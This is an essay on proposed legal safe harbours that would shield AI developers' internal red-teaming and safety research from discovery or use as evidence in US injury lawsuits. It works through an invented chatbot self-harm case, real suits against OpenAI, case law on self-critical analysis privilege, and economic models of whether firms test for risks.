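# Legal Safe Harbours for AI Developers' Own Safety Research

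## What a safe harbour for developers' safety research would protect

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from a particular legal consequence if it meets specified conditions. Scholars and legislators have proposed one for the safety research that AI developers do on their own systems. That research includes the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws), risk assessments, and employees' written warnings. Developers produce it to catch dangers early, but if a system later hurts someone, the same documents can help prove in court that the developer knew of the danger. Supporters of a safe harbour think this risk gives companies a reason to test less and write less down. Critics think a safe harbour would hide known dangers from the people harmed by them. The debate is mostly about the United States, where a party to a lawsuit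 can force the other side to hand over many of its internal documents.

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a chatbot. Its red team runs 200 long simulated conversations with a user in distress, and in 14 of them the chatbot ends up encouraging self-harm. The team sends the head of product a written report of these results and recommends a delay. The company adds a filter instead. The filter catches single alarming messages but misses conversations that drift over several hours, and one of the testers points this out in an email. The company releases the chatbot anyway. Four months later, a user injures himself after a conversation of this kind, and he sues.

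### Following the report into court

His main claim is negligence. To win, he has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused his injury. The duty is probably the easiest to show. Under US law, everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Foreseeability also matters later in the case, because courts usually refuse to hold a defendant liable for an injury it could not have foreseen.

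When he files the suit, the user has never seen the red team's report and may not know it exists, but he can still allege what he believes the company's files contain. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, did this in October 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI alleged "on information and belief" that the company's internal reports and testing data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises and self-harm.

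The files themselves come out in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents. The user's lawyers ask for every test of the chatbot's behaviour around self-harm, and the company has to produce the report and the email unless it has a legal ground for withholding them. One round of discovery can serve many plaintiffs, so a single damaging report could matter in all their cases. At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, partly to deal with shared discovery, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By August the court had approved four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*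 (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in October, and that the organisation behind the suits expects them to join the same proceeding.

A plaintiff who has the report can show it to the jury as proof only if the judge rules it admissible. The company could object that the report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. That objection usually fails, because the rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use what a company's employees wrote in the course of their jobs against the company. The company could also object that the report would bias the jury more than inform it. That argument is hard to win when the report describes a test of the very fault that the plaintiff complains about.

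Once jurors have the report, it helps the plaintiff most on foreseeability and reasonable care. It shows that the injury was foreseeable, because the red team predicted it in the same kind of conversation. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care, jurors can weigh a failure in 14 out of 200 conversations against the cost of the delay that the team recommended. The report helps much less on causation. It is good evidence that the chatbot can encourage self-harm, but to show that it did so here, and that he would otherwise have been safe, the plaintiff needs the log of his own conversation and probably medical experts.

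A general report is limited evidence even of foreseeability. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A red-team report on violent users would show that a developer knew of that type of danger, but not that it knew about this man. Courts have some discretion over how specific the foresight must be, and van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept".

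The Raine case shows why the date of a document matters. The family relies heavily on test scores. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with one harmful prompt at a time. It scored 73.5 percent in tests of whole conversations, which OpenAI published in August 2025 with its newer model, GPT-5. That same month, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The family argues that OpenAI knew of the problem. But both publications came out after Adam's death, and neither establishes when OpenAI learned of it, so the family pleads in the alternative that OpenAI found the flaw either in testing before the May 2024 launch or in the months that followed. These are allegations, and OpenAI's files may or may not support them. A dated internal report like the one in the invented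 case would supply the missing evidence of when OpenAI knew.

Other claims depend less on what the company knew, or depend on it differently. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took due care. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a product. If a court treats it as one, then under the California law that the Raine family invokes, its design is defective when it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or when its dangers outweigh its benefits. Knowledge is not part of that test, though the red team's numbers would still help to measure the danger. A claim for failure to warn covers dangers that the maker knew of or could have known of at the time, and the report proves that the maker knew. A company can also be sued for deception. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and their primary charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix,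 is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. In such a suit, an internal report helps the plaintiff because it contradicts what the company told the public.

The red team's report may harm the company most on the question of punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the plaintiff's losses as punishment and depend largely on the defendant's state of mind. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so who received the report may matter as much as its contents. If it went no higher than a junior engineer, the plaintiff will struggle to make that link. But if the head of product read it and shipped the chatbot with a fix that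 a tester had called partial, the plaintiff has nearly the whole case for punitive damages in two documents.

Plaintiffs' lawyers already use evidence of what developers knew about risks. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Their lawyers said that the October amendment changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about Altman and cites, as proof of knowledge, a safety researcher's public remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So far the plaintiffs have had to base much of their case on knowledge on resignation statements,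 press reports and OpenAI's own publications, though internal warnings, if they exist, would be stronger evidence.

The report can also help the defence. The company in the invented case tested its chatbot and added a filter. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so a rival that had never run a red team would also have difficulty defending itself before a jury. The company that tested is at legal risk because of the gap between what its testers found and what it then did.

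### Three rules with one name

Writers on AI policy use "safe harbour" for three different rules. Only one of them would prevent the user from obtaining the red team's report or limit what he could do with it.

One kind of safe harbour protects outside researchers from the developer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who got a chatbot to misbehave risked losing the account or being sued, and the team knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They asked developers to make two voluntary commitments, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a developer would not sue good-faith researchers under the main US anti-hacking statute or the copyright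 rules against breaking technical locks, and would waive its own terms of service for their work. Under the technical commitment, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. Longpre and colleagues cared most that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

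This idea has gained some support. OpenAI widened its own policy to cover academic research on model safety in response to an early draft of the paper. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. In June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) set out a policy proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, launched a standard framework for firms to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that the framework builds on the Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

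None of this applies to the hypothetical case, in which the red team works for the developer and a user is suing. An outsider's findings might even increase the developer's legal exposure, since a company can hardly deny knowing about a flaw that was reported to it.

Another kind of rule gives a developer immunity, or at least a defence, if it meets a standard. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki), would free developers from civil liability for a system's errors when a professional uses it in serving a client. The developer would first have to publish a model specification, which sets out how the system should behave, and a model card, which VentureBeat describes as a public technical brief. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would limit suits over catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It would protect companies that publish safety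 reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). A Texas statute already gives a defence to some developers who discover a violation through their own testing.

Neither bill would protect the company in the invented case, because its user was not a professional serving a client and one injury is far below the Illinois threshold. Where an immunity does apply, the plaintiff loses however damning the report is. Immunity is therefore an alternative to changing the rules of evidence, since developers would test and publish to free themselves from liability. But under the Illinois bill, a company that acted recklessly loses its protection, and an unheeded warning from a red team is good evidence of recklessness, so the parties would still fight over the report.

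Under a protection for the developer's own research, the user can still sue, and the company still pays if he proves his case. The protection is an evidence shield, which limits whether he can get the developer's report or what he can do with it. Legislators could create a privilege, a right to withhold the report from both discovery and the court. They could let the user's lawyers read it but keep it from the jury. Or they could set a use limit, so that the jury could take the report as proof that the chatbot had the fault but not as proof that the company knew or was reckless. A use limit would affect punitive damages most. The usual proposal shields only the developer's written analysis, so the user can still prove what happened and how the chatbot behaved, and he keeps his chat log.

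Official support for sheltering developers was limited in 2024. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, records that only a small minority of commenters raised safe harbours. Senator Dick Durbin warned against exempting developers from liability for the harms they cause. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted a narrow provision for "industry and researchers" who take part in good-faith audits, which would cover the first kind of rule and some of the third. NTIA suggested that a safe harbour might help companies share safety information with one another, but it called only for a thorough study that would include the people affected. An evidence shield would cover records of testing, but NTIA observed that these records can help people harmed by an AI system, who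 often lack the information to prove the harm.

US law already protects a little of this material. Lawyer-client privilege can cover tests that a company runs mainly to get legal advice, and a rule of evidence stops a plaintiff from using repairs that a company makes after an injury as proof of fault. Advocates of a new shield find these protections too narrow. The repair rule does not cover a warning that came before the injury, and courts have mostly been reluctant to recognise a judge-made privilege for self-critical analysis. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that lawyer-client privilege leaves out routine testing and can lapse if the company shows the results to a regulator or shares them too freely among its own staff.

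## Why liability might discourage testing, and how a shield changes the choice

In a negligence suit, a developer that found a flaw in its own model can be worse off than one that never looked, so a developer that fears lawsuits might test less, or test and write less down. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this worry about AI companies in 2024, as an example of how negligence law can lead a company to reduce its legal exposure instead of the actual danger. A new evidence shield would remove the legal disadvantage of knowing about a flaw. Its supporters expect developers to find and fix more flaws, so that fewer people get hurt, even if each injured person has a weaker case.

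The worry became harder to dismiss in March 2026, when juries in two states decided against Meta in the same week. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for failing to protect minors from online predators and for misleading the public about safety, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* attributed the plaintiffs' success largely to evidence of what the companies did internally. The documents disclosed in US litigation are damaging. In 2023, for instance, Meta found that one Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three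 months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*.

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public, and internal research does the most damage to a company whose public statements contradict it. A company lawyer could conclude from the case that Meta should never have studied the question, but could just as well advise the company to act on its research, or at least to stop contradicting it.

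By October, commentators were applying the lawyer's first conclusion to AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," and they expected companies' chief lawyers to push for less candor. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, predicted that records of testing and internal warnings would shape what judges and juries find. Neither article names an AI developer that has tested less for this reason. The argument is still mostly a prediction from incentives. An invented example shows what has to be true for it to work.

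### A developer's choice in numbers

In this example, a developer is deciding whether to run a test that costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance that its model has a certain flaw, and the test will find the flaw if it is there. If the flaw is not fixed, it will do $100 million of harm. A fix costs $10 million and reduces the harm to $40 million. If the developer never tested, there is a 30% chance that a court will hold it liable for the harm. If a record shows that it knew of the flaw, the chance is 90%, even if it made the fix. A liable developer pays for all the harm.

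If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 20% × 30% × 100, or 6. If it tests, it pays 1 for the test. One time in five it also finds the flaw, spends 10 on the fix and has a 90% chance of paying for the remaining 40 of harm, which together cost 46 on average. The expected cost of testing is therefore 1 + 20% × 46, or 10.2, so a developer that cares only about its own costs will not test.

Suppose a shield keeps the record out of the case and the chance of liability goes back to 30%. Testing and fixing then costs 1 + 20% × (10 + 30% × 40), or 5.4. This is less than the 6 it costs not to test, so the developer tests. If it finds the flaw, it also fixes it, because fixing the flaw costs 22 and leaving it costs 30.

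The total cost to society counts everyone's losses, whoever bears them. Without the test it is 20% × 100, or 20. With the test and the fix it is 1 + 20% × (10 + 40), or 11. The shield therefore reduces the total by 9, and injured people as a group are better off too. Without the test they expect 20 of harm and 6 of compensation, a net loss of 14. With the shield they expect 8 of harm and 2.4 of compensation, a net loss of 5.6.

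The incentive argument is fragile even in this example, which is its strongest case. The developer gains only 0.6 by testing under the shield. If the test cost more than 1.6, the developer would not run it, although the test would be worth running for society at any price up to 10. A developer that expects to pay for less than a third of the harm it causes has little reason to look for flaws, and a shield doesn't change that. The shield also has to remove nearly all the liability risk that the test record adds. If the chance of liability fell only to 40%, testing would cost the developer 6.2 in total, and it would choose not to test. Most proposals would leave the plaintiff free to prove the underlying facts in other ways, so a real shield might well fail to lower the chance to 30%.

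### Making ignorance more expensive

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still oppose a shield. The developer in the example avoids testing partly because not testing costs it so little, and courts can raise that cost. A jury can find a company negligent for failing to test. Courts can also treat a company as if it knew what it should have found out, a doctrine called constructive knowledge.

The cost of not testing rises with the chance of liability for an untested model. It is 8 at a 40% chance and 12 at 60%. At 51% it is 10.2, the same as the cost of testing and fixing. Above 51%, the developer tests even without a shield, and the people it injures keep the evidence that a shield would deny them.

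In theory this is the better solution, but in practice it depends on what developers expect courts to do, and they have little evidence to guide them. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that make general-purpose models. They also point out that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that the great majority of viable claims settle first. A plaintiff who blames a company for not testing will usually have to show that a proper test would have caught the flaw, which is difficult when nobody ran one. A legislature could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring the tests.

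The 90% figure is also open to challenge. It isn't obvious why this developer should lose nine times out of ten when it looked for a flaw, found it and spent 10 to prevent 60 of harm. If jurors gave it enough credit for the fix to bring its chance of liability below 37.5%, testing would pay even without a shield. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue in court that they took pains to protect users and reduce harm. A legislature could strengthen that defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a law that treats investigating and documenting risks as evidence that a developer was not negligent.

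Much of the disagreement about shields depends on this figure. If juries generally recognise a good fix, a careful developer has little to fear from its own records. Supporters of a shield have to believe that juries will often punish a developer for what it knew and overlook the fix, or that developers think juries will. The fear is most realistic when the fix was partial, like the filter in the invented chatbot case. But critics most want juries to be able to judge developers that release a model with a partial fix.

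### What the economic theory adds

Economists have studied the general version of this problem for decades, usually starting from Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which compares how well different liability rules encourage people to learn about the dangers they create and then to take care. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's main results: strict liability leads to the best level of both learning and care, while the outcome under negligence varies with the details of the rule, including whether liability depends only on the care someone took or also on whether they chose to become informed.

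The example shows why strict liability gives developers a good incentive to test. If the developer pays for the harm in every case, not testing costs it 20, while testing and fixing costs it 11. These equal the costs to society, so the developer makes the choice that is best for society. The record of the test no longer affects whether the developer is liable, which removes most of the case for a shield.

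A negligence rule can even produce too much testing, because someone who meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell reached this conclusion in another 1992 paper. Suppose that in the example a developer that doesn't test always pays for the harm, and one that tests and fixes the problem never does. Testing then reduces the developer's costs from 20 to 3, a gain of 17, while society still gains only 9. Part of the developer's gain is compensation that injured people no longer receive. The theory therefore predicts that a negligence rule discourages testing when courts are lenient towards developers that didn't test and harsh towards those that did, but not in general.

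In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reported that strict liability was winning support by October 2026 as a way to control the risks of the most advanced models, but he warned that it might not work and could curtail open-source development. Strict liability would also leave some of the disincentive to test in place, because an internal warning could still expose a developer to punitive damages.

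Insurance can give companies another reason not to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle extended Shavell's analysis to companies that dislike risk and can buy liability cover. In their model, a company that investigates may learn that its activity is the dangerous kind and that it will have to spend heavily on care, while a company that stays uninformed can insure against the whole range of outcomes. They found that companies may prefer not to know under either strict liability or negligence, even though information in the model is free. An evidence shield would not remove this incentive, because the incentive does not depend on what could be used in court. It isn't clear how far the problem applies to AI, since van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the leading developers had such insurance.

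*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) is the economic work closest to the argument for a shield, though it concerns customers rather than courts. It examines whether firms should have to tell buyers what they learn about the dangers of their products. In the model, each firm can pay to find out how much harm its product does. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that gets a bad result has to publish it and loses sales. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested, so they treat the firms with the worst results the same as untested ones.

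Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary, because a firm that tests can withhold bad results, while one that doesn't test faces the suspicion buyers have of any silent firm. Polinsky and Shavell also show that mandatory disclosure can leave firms with too little reason to test. When demand is linear, the information is worth only half as much to the firm as to society. But voluntary disclosure leaves some buyers with products they would have refused had they known the truth. Either rule can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

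Discovery is a kind of mandatory disclosure, so the result that people look harder when they can hide what they find gives the shield argument some support. That support is limited for two reasons. First, the benefit of extra testing in the model comes from good news that reaches buyers, and nobody uses bad news to repair a product. Even when Polinsky and Shavell add negligence, each firm has to choose its level of care before it learns the risk. Second, their courts make no mistakes, so every firm takes proper care and none is liable. The model therefore excludes the case that supporters of a shield worry about, in which a careful developer loses in court because of its own records.

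Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also require disclosure. They doubt that regulators know enough to control testing that well. For example, they note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

### When the developer tests anyway

Large AI developers already test their models, and some of their research would continue regardless of the law of evidence, because their engineers need the results and customers may ask for them. A shield can lead a reluctant developer to test, but for research that would happen anyway, it can only change what the developer does with the results.

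Suppose the developer has run the test and found the flaw, and that the fix costs 25 instead of 10. The fix is still well worth making because it lowers the total cost to society from 100 to 65 (25 for the fix and 40 for the remaining harm). The table gives the developer's own expected costs from this point on.

| Legal rule | Cost if it fixes the flaw | Cost if it leaves the flaw | What it does |
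|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 61 | 90 | Fixes |
| Unconditional shield | 37 | 30 | Leaves the flaw |
| Shield only if it fixes | 37 | 90 | Fixes |

Without a shield, a developer that leaves the flaw has a 90% chance of paying for 100 of harm, so it spends 25 on the fix. An unconditional shield reduces that chance to 30%. The fix would then save the developer only 18 in expected damages, less than the 25 it costs, so the developer leaves the flaw and society is 35 worse off than without the shield. In its simplest form, the deterrence objection is that the shield reduces the legal risk the record created, which was the developer's reason to fix the flaw.

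If the developer gets the shield only when it fixes the flaw, it again has a reason to fix it. But people who are injured despite the fix can expect less compensation. Their losses are 40 either way, and they can expect to recover 36 without a shield but 12 with the conditional shield.

The effect of such a condition also depends on how it defines a fix. Suppose a superficial patch costs 2 and reduces the harm from 100 to 95. If the patch earns the shield, the developer will choose it, because it costs 30.5 in total, against 37 for the real fix. Even a strict definition may discourage further work. Suppose another improvement, after the real fix, would cost 10 and reduce the harm from 40 to 20. It would save an unshielded developer 18 in expected damages, which is more than it costs, but a shielded developer only 6. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly criticise rules that give developers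 immunity for meeting a standard, which they think would weaken the incentive to exceed it.

The conditional shield also has a less obvious weakness. If the developer had not already tested, and knew that a fix would cost 25, it would still not test under the conditional shield, because testing and fixing would cost 8.4 on average, compared with 6 for not testing. The unconditional shield would not lead it to test either, because testing and then leaving the flaw would cost 7. A conditional shield on its own therefore works best for flaws that are cheap to fix, and another measure is needed to get developers to test when fixes are expensive.

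### Assumptions that could change the answer

In the example, a developer that tests always leaves a record. A real developer might ask its staff to report serious findings in conversation rather than by email. If that brought its chance of liability back to 30%, it could test and fix for 5.4, as it could under a shield. This would only work up to a point, because plaintiffs' lawyers can question employees under oath and a large red team can hardly work without written results. Even so, fear of litigation may affect what developers write down more than whether they test, in which case a shield would mainly improve the records. Better records could be valuable, since an unwritten warning may never reach the people who decide on a release, but this is a smaller benefit than the one in the example.

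The developer also correctly estimates the chance of a flaw at 20%. Even with the shield, testing is worthwhile only if the developer believes that chance is above 12.5%. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be the ones that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. A shield would change those companies' behaviour least.

In the example, the award is the same whether or not the developer knew. In reality, knowledge can add punitive damages. If these raised by half the average award against a developer that knew, testing and fixing would cost it 13.8. Without a shield, courts would then have to hold developers that hadn't tested liable 69% of the time, instead of 51%, before testing became the cheaper choice. A use limit that removed only the punitive damages would bring the cost back to 10.2, which is a big saving, but the developer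 still wouldn't test.

Very large harms also change the calculation, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a court could collect at most 40 from this developer, the developer would pay the same damages for 40 of harm as for 100. With no shield, or with an unconditional one, even a fix that cost 10 would save it nothing in damages, so it would leave the flaw in place. A shield conditional on the fix would still work at that price, because fixing the flaw would lower the chance of having to pay damages. The developer would expect to pay 22 in total if it made the fix and 36 if it didn't. If the fix cost 25, the total with the fix would rise to 37, and even the conditional shield would narrowly fail.

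Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a developer loses money from harm only in court. Injuries also drive away customers and attract regulators. Suppose that every 100 of harm costs the developer another 35 in lost business, whatever a court decides. The original developer, with the fix at 10, would then break even on testing without a shield. It takes even less lost business to answer the deterrence objection. With the fix at 25 and an unconditional shield, the developer goes back to fixing the flaw once lost business exceeds about 12 per 100 of harm. Between 12 and 35, a shield would get the cheaper flaw found and fixed without causing the developer to neglect the expensive one. Nobody knows whether real AI developers fall in that range, and studies of industries that already have such protections are a better guide than invented numbers.

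## Keeping safety research out of evidence

An evidence shield lowers a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit only if the plaintiff can't prove the same points some other way. In the invented chatbot case, the type of shield on the red team's report (a privilege, a rule of inadmissibility or a use limit) determines what the injured user could still prove.

### The report under each kind of shield

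If the report is privileged, the company can withhold it but would normally have to list it among the documents withheld, so the user's lawyers would probably learn that it exists, when the red team wrote it and who received it. They could not read it or ask a witness what it said. However, Eichen and colleagues point out that lawyer-client privilege leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. The lawyers could therefore ask employees what the chatbot does, even if the employees know this only from the privileged report.

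A harder choice in drafting a privilege for safety research is whether to let the lawyers ask the head of product what he or she knew about the flaw on the day of the release. Lawyer-client privilege would allow the question, because it protects communications but not the facts people know. If the new privilege worked the same way, an honest head of product would have to admit knowing about the flaw, and the user would have most of what he wanted from the report except the numbers and the recommendation to delay. If the privilege blocked the question, it would hide what the company knew as well as what it wrote.

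The user could also have an expert repeat the red team's work by holding a few hundred long conversations with the same version of the chatbot and counting the failures. That would prove the flaw but not that the company knew of it, and it would take money and the company's cooperation, especially if the company had since retired that version. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how badly such an effort can go. In the *Cahoo* litigation, over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, one state agency put the cost of checking contractors' emails for privileged material at $1.5 million. The court rejected that as a reason to withhold records and held that whoever controls the data must propose whose files to search and which search terms to use. But negotiations over the format of the electronic records stalled for months,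 and the court barred the plaintiffs' expert on algorithms from testifying because the disclosures about his evidence broke the rules.

If the report is inadmissible but still discoverable, the user's lawyers can read it before trial. They can then copy the red team's prompts, and they know which conversations to try and which testers to question. At trial they still have to prove the flaw through their own expert and the company's knowledge through witnesses. The rule also has to cover a head of product who testifies that nobody foresaw the problem. If the lawyers may use the report to contradict that testimony, company witnesses will choose their words carefully and the report will usually stay out of evidence. If the lawyers may not, the company can mislead the jury at little risk.

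A use limit lets the jury see the report, but the judge tells jurors that they can use it to decide whether the chatbot had the flaw, not whether the company knew. The existing rule on repairs made after an injury is also a use limit, since a plaintiff can't use a repair to prove fault but can use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. Jurors may find the instruction hard to follow because the report would be addressed to the head of product and dated before the release. The judge could remove the names and dates. The company could also admit the flaw and then argue that the jury doesn't need to see the report.

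The exact wording of a use limit matters for negligence. If the limit only bars using the research to prove what the company actually knew, the user can still argue that any competent test would have found a flaw that appears in 14 of 200 attempts, so the company should have known about it. That argument could win him compensation but is unlikely to win him punitive damages.

| What the user's lawyers can do | Privilege | Inadmissibility | Use limit |
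|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report before trial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use it to plan their own tests and questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Show it to the jury to prove the flaw | No | No | Yes |
| Show it to the jury to prove that the company knew | No | No | No |
| Prove the flaw from the chat log and new tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask witnesses what they knew | Depends on the wording | Usually | Usually |

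### The judge-made privilege for self-critical analysis

US judges have already tried the strongest of these shields. Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966, and his estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the hospital withhold them. The hospital held these meetings to keep its accreditation, and the doctors understood that whatever they said was confidential. The judge thought they would stop criticising one another's work if a plaintiff's lawyer could read the minutes. He made the privilege qualified, so a plaintiff who showed exceptional necessity could still get the minutes. He cited no study of how doctors behave and mentioned only one witness, a doctor.

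*Bredice* is a poor fit for a red team. The hospital staff were reviewing treatment that had ended, and the judge considered later opinions about it irrelevant to whether it had been negligent. The red team wrote before the release, and its opinion matters because the company had it in time to act. But other courts soon applied the idea outside hospitals. In *Banks v. Lockheed-Georgia Co.* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia used it to protect a company's candid reports on its own efforts to comply with employment discrimination law.

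The U.S. Supreme Court was much less willing to create new privileges. In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure. The commission demanded her file and those of five men who she said had been treated better. The university wanted to withhold confidential peer reviews unless the commission showed a special need for them beyond their relevance, but the justices unanimously rejected that requirement.

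Justice Harry Blackmun explained that federal judges may create privileges case by case but should do so sparingly, because each one keeps evidence from the courts. They should be especially reluctant where Congress has weighed the competing concerns and not created a privilege itself. He added that any proof of discrimination was probably in the files the university wanted to withhold. He also saw no principled way to limit the privilege to universities, since publishers and law firms could make the same claim. In answering a separate argument about academic freedom, he doubted that reviewers would become less candid. Some might, but others might support their criticisms with specific examples.

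Much of this applies to AI developers. A red team's files are the most likely place to find proof that a company knew of a danger. If AI companies got protection, makers of cars or drugs could ask for it too. Testers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their work might write more precisely. The decision is a weaker precedent in a private injury suit, though, because Congress had given the commission a right to relevant evidence.

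Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a privilege for safety research in particular. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, slipped on deck and injured his back, and he blamed oil from a leaking fitting. The shipping company gave him a few redacted extracts from the minutes of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest as self-critical analysis. A magistrate upheld the refusal. The captain and the chief mate then relied on that ruling when they declined to say who had known what about the leak, which extended the privilege from the minutes to what the officers remembered. Dowling lost at trial, and the Ninth Circuit ordered a new one.

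*Dowling* is best known for a test that the court recited but did not need to decide the case. Under that test, the company must have produced the information by critically analysing itself. The public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and discovery must be likely to reduce that flow. The company must also have expected the document to remain confidential when it wrote it, and have kept it so. A federal district court observed in *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018) that trial courts around the country seemed to be applying a version of this test more often than an older one.

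The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover routine safety reviews before an accident. The judges thought companies have plenty of other reasons to carry out these reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. They pointed out that carmakers kept testing after an internal memo about costs exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. They doubted that companies normally keep such reviews secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards and telling nobody. They also warned that a privilege for product safety reviews would put a "nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs who have to prove malice.

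The court treated investigations after an accident differently because it thought fear of disclosure was more likely to suppress a frank account of the causes. Under that distinction, the company in the chatbot case would have to produce its red team's report but would have a better claim to withhold an inquiry into the user's injury. Anyone who wants developers to find flaws before release would want the reverse. Even the claim for later inquiries is weak. At least one trial judge in the region has since ordered a company to produce its analysis of an accident, on the ground that neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court has recognised the privilege.

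*Bredice* and *Dowling* rest on opposite guesses about how people behave, and neither court had data. In the numerical example of the developer deciding whether to test, the *Dowling* guess is correct if courts often hold developers liable for untested products, and the *Bredice* guess is correct if not testing exposes them to little liability. A privilege that depends on a judge's later guess is also of little use to a developer deciding whether to run a test.

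Some claims of privilege still succeed. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* cites *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which a trial court let the airline withhold reviews by private consultants. But the plaintiffs were suing over forced retirement, not over an injury the reviews had predicted. The privilege would also be a poor defence against a government investigation. According to the Ninth Circuit, federal appeals courts have refused to apply it against the Federal Trade Commission and the tax authorities.

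State law, rather than federal precedent, governs privilege in most suits by people injured by an AI system. Negligence and product liability are state-law claims, and a federal court that hears them applies the state's privilege rules. California's evidence code forbids judges to create privileges, and a state appeals court rejected a privilege for self-critical analysis on that ground in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). The suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge is coordinating are in California's state courts, so only legislation could add such a privilege there.

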